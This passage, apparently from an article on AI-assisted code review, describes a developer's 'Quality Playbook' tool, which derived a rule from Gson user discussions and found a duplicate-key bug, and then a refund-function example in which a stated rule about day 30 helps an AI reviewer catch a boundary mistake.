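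AI can also collect rules from places other than the code. The developer with the bus app built a tool called the Quality Playbook, in which a model lists the behaviour each source file appears to guarantee. It then combines these lists with the project's documents to derive requirements and checks for gaps. For Gson, a Google library that reads JSON data, the tool used discussions among users that went back to 2016. It found that Gson accepted duplicate names if the first one had an empty value, as in `{"size": null, "size": 5}`, although users relied on it to reject them. Thousands of tests and many code reviews had missed the bug, but the tool derived the rule from what users had said they needed. Google accepted the fix. This is one success, reported by the developer, who has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

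For the refund function, the owner's answer about day 30 is therefore useful even without a proof. An AI reviewer that sees only `days < 30` has little reason to object, but if it also has the rule that day 30 counts, it can find the mistake. Because it also reads the code, it may notice an unexplained delay that the rule doesn't mention.
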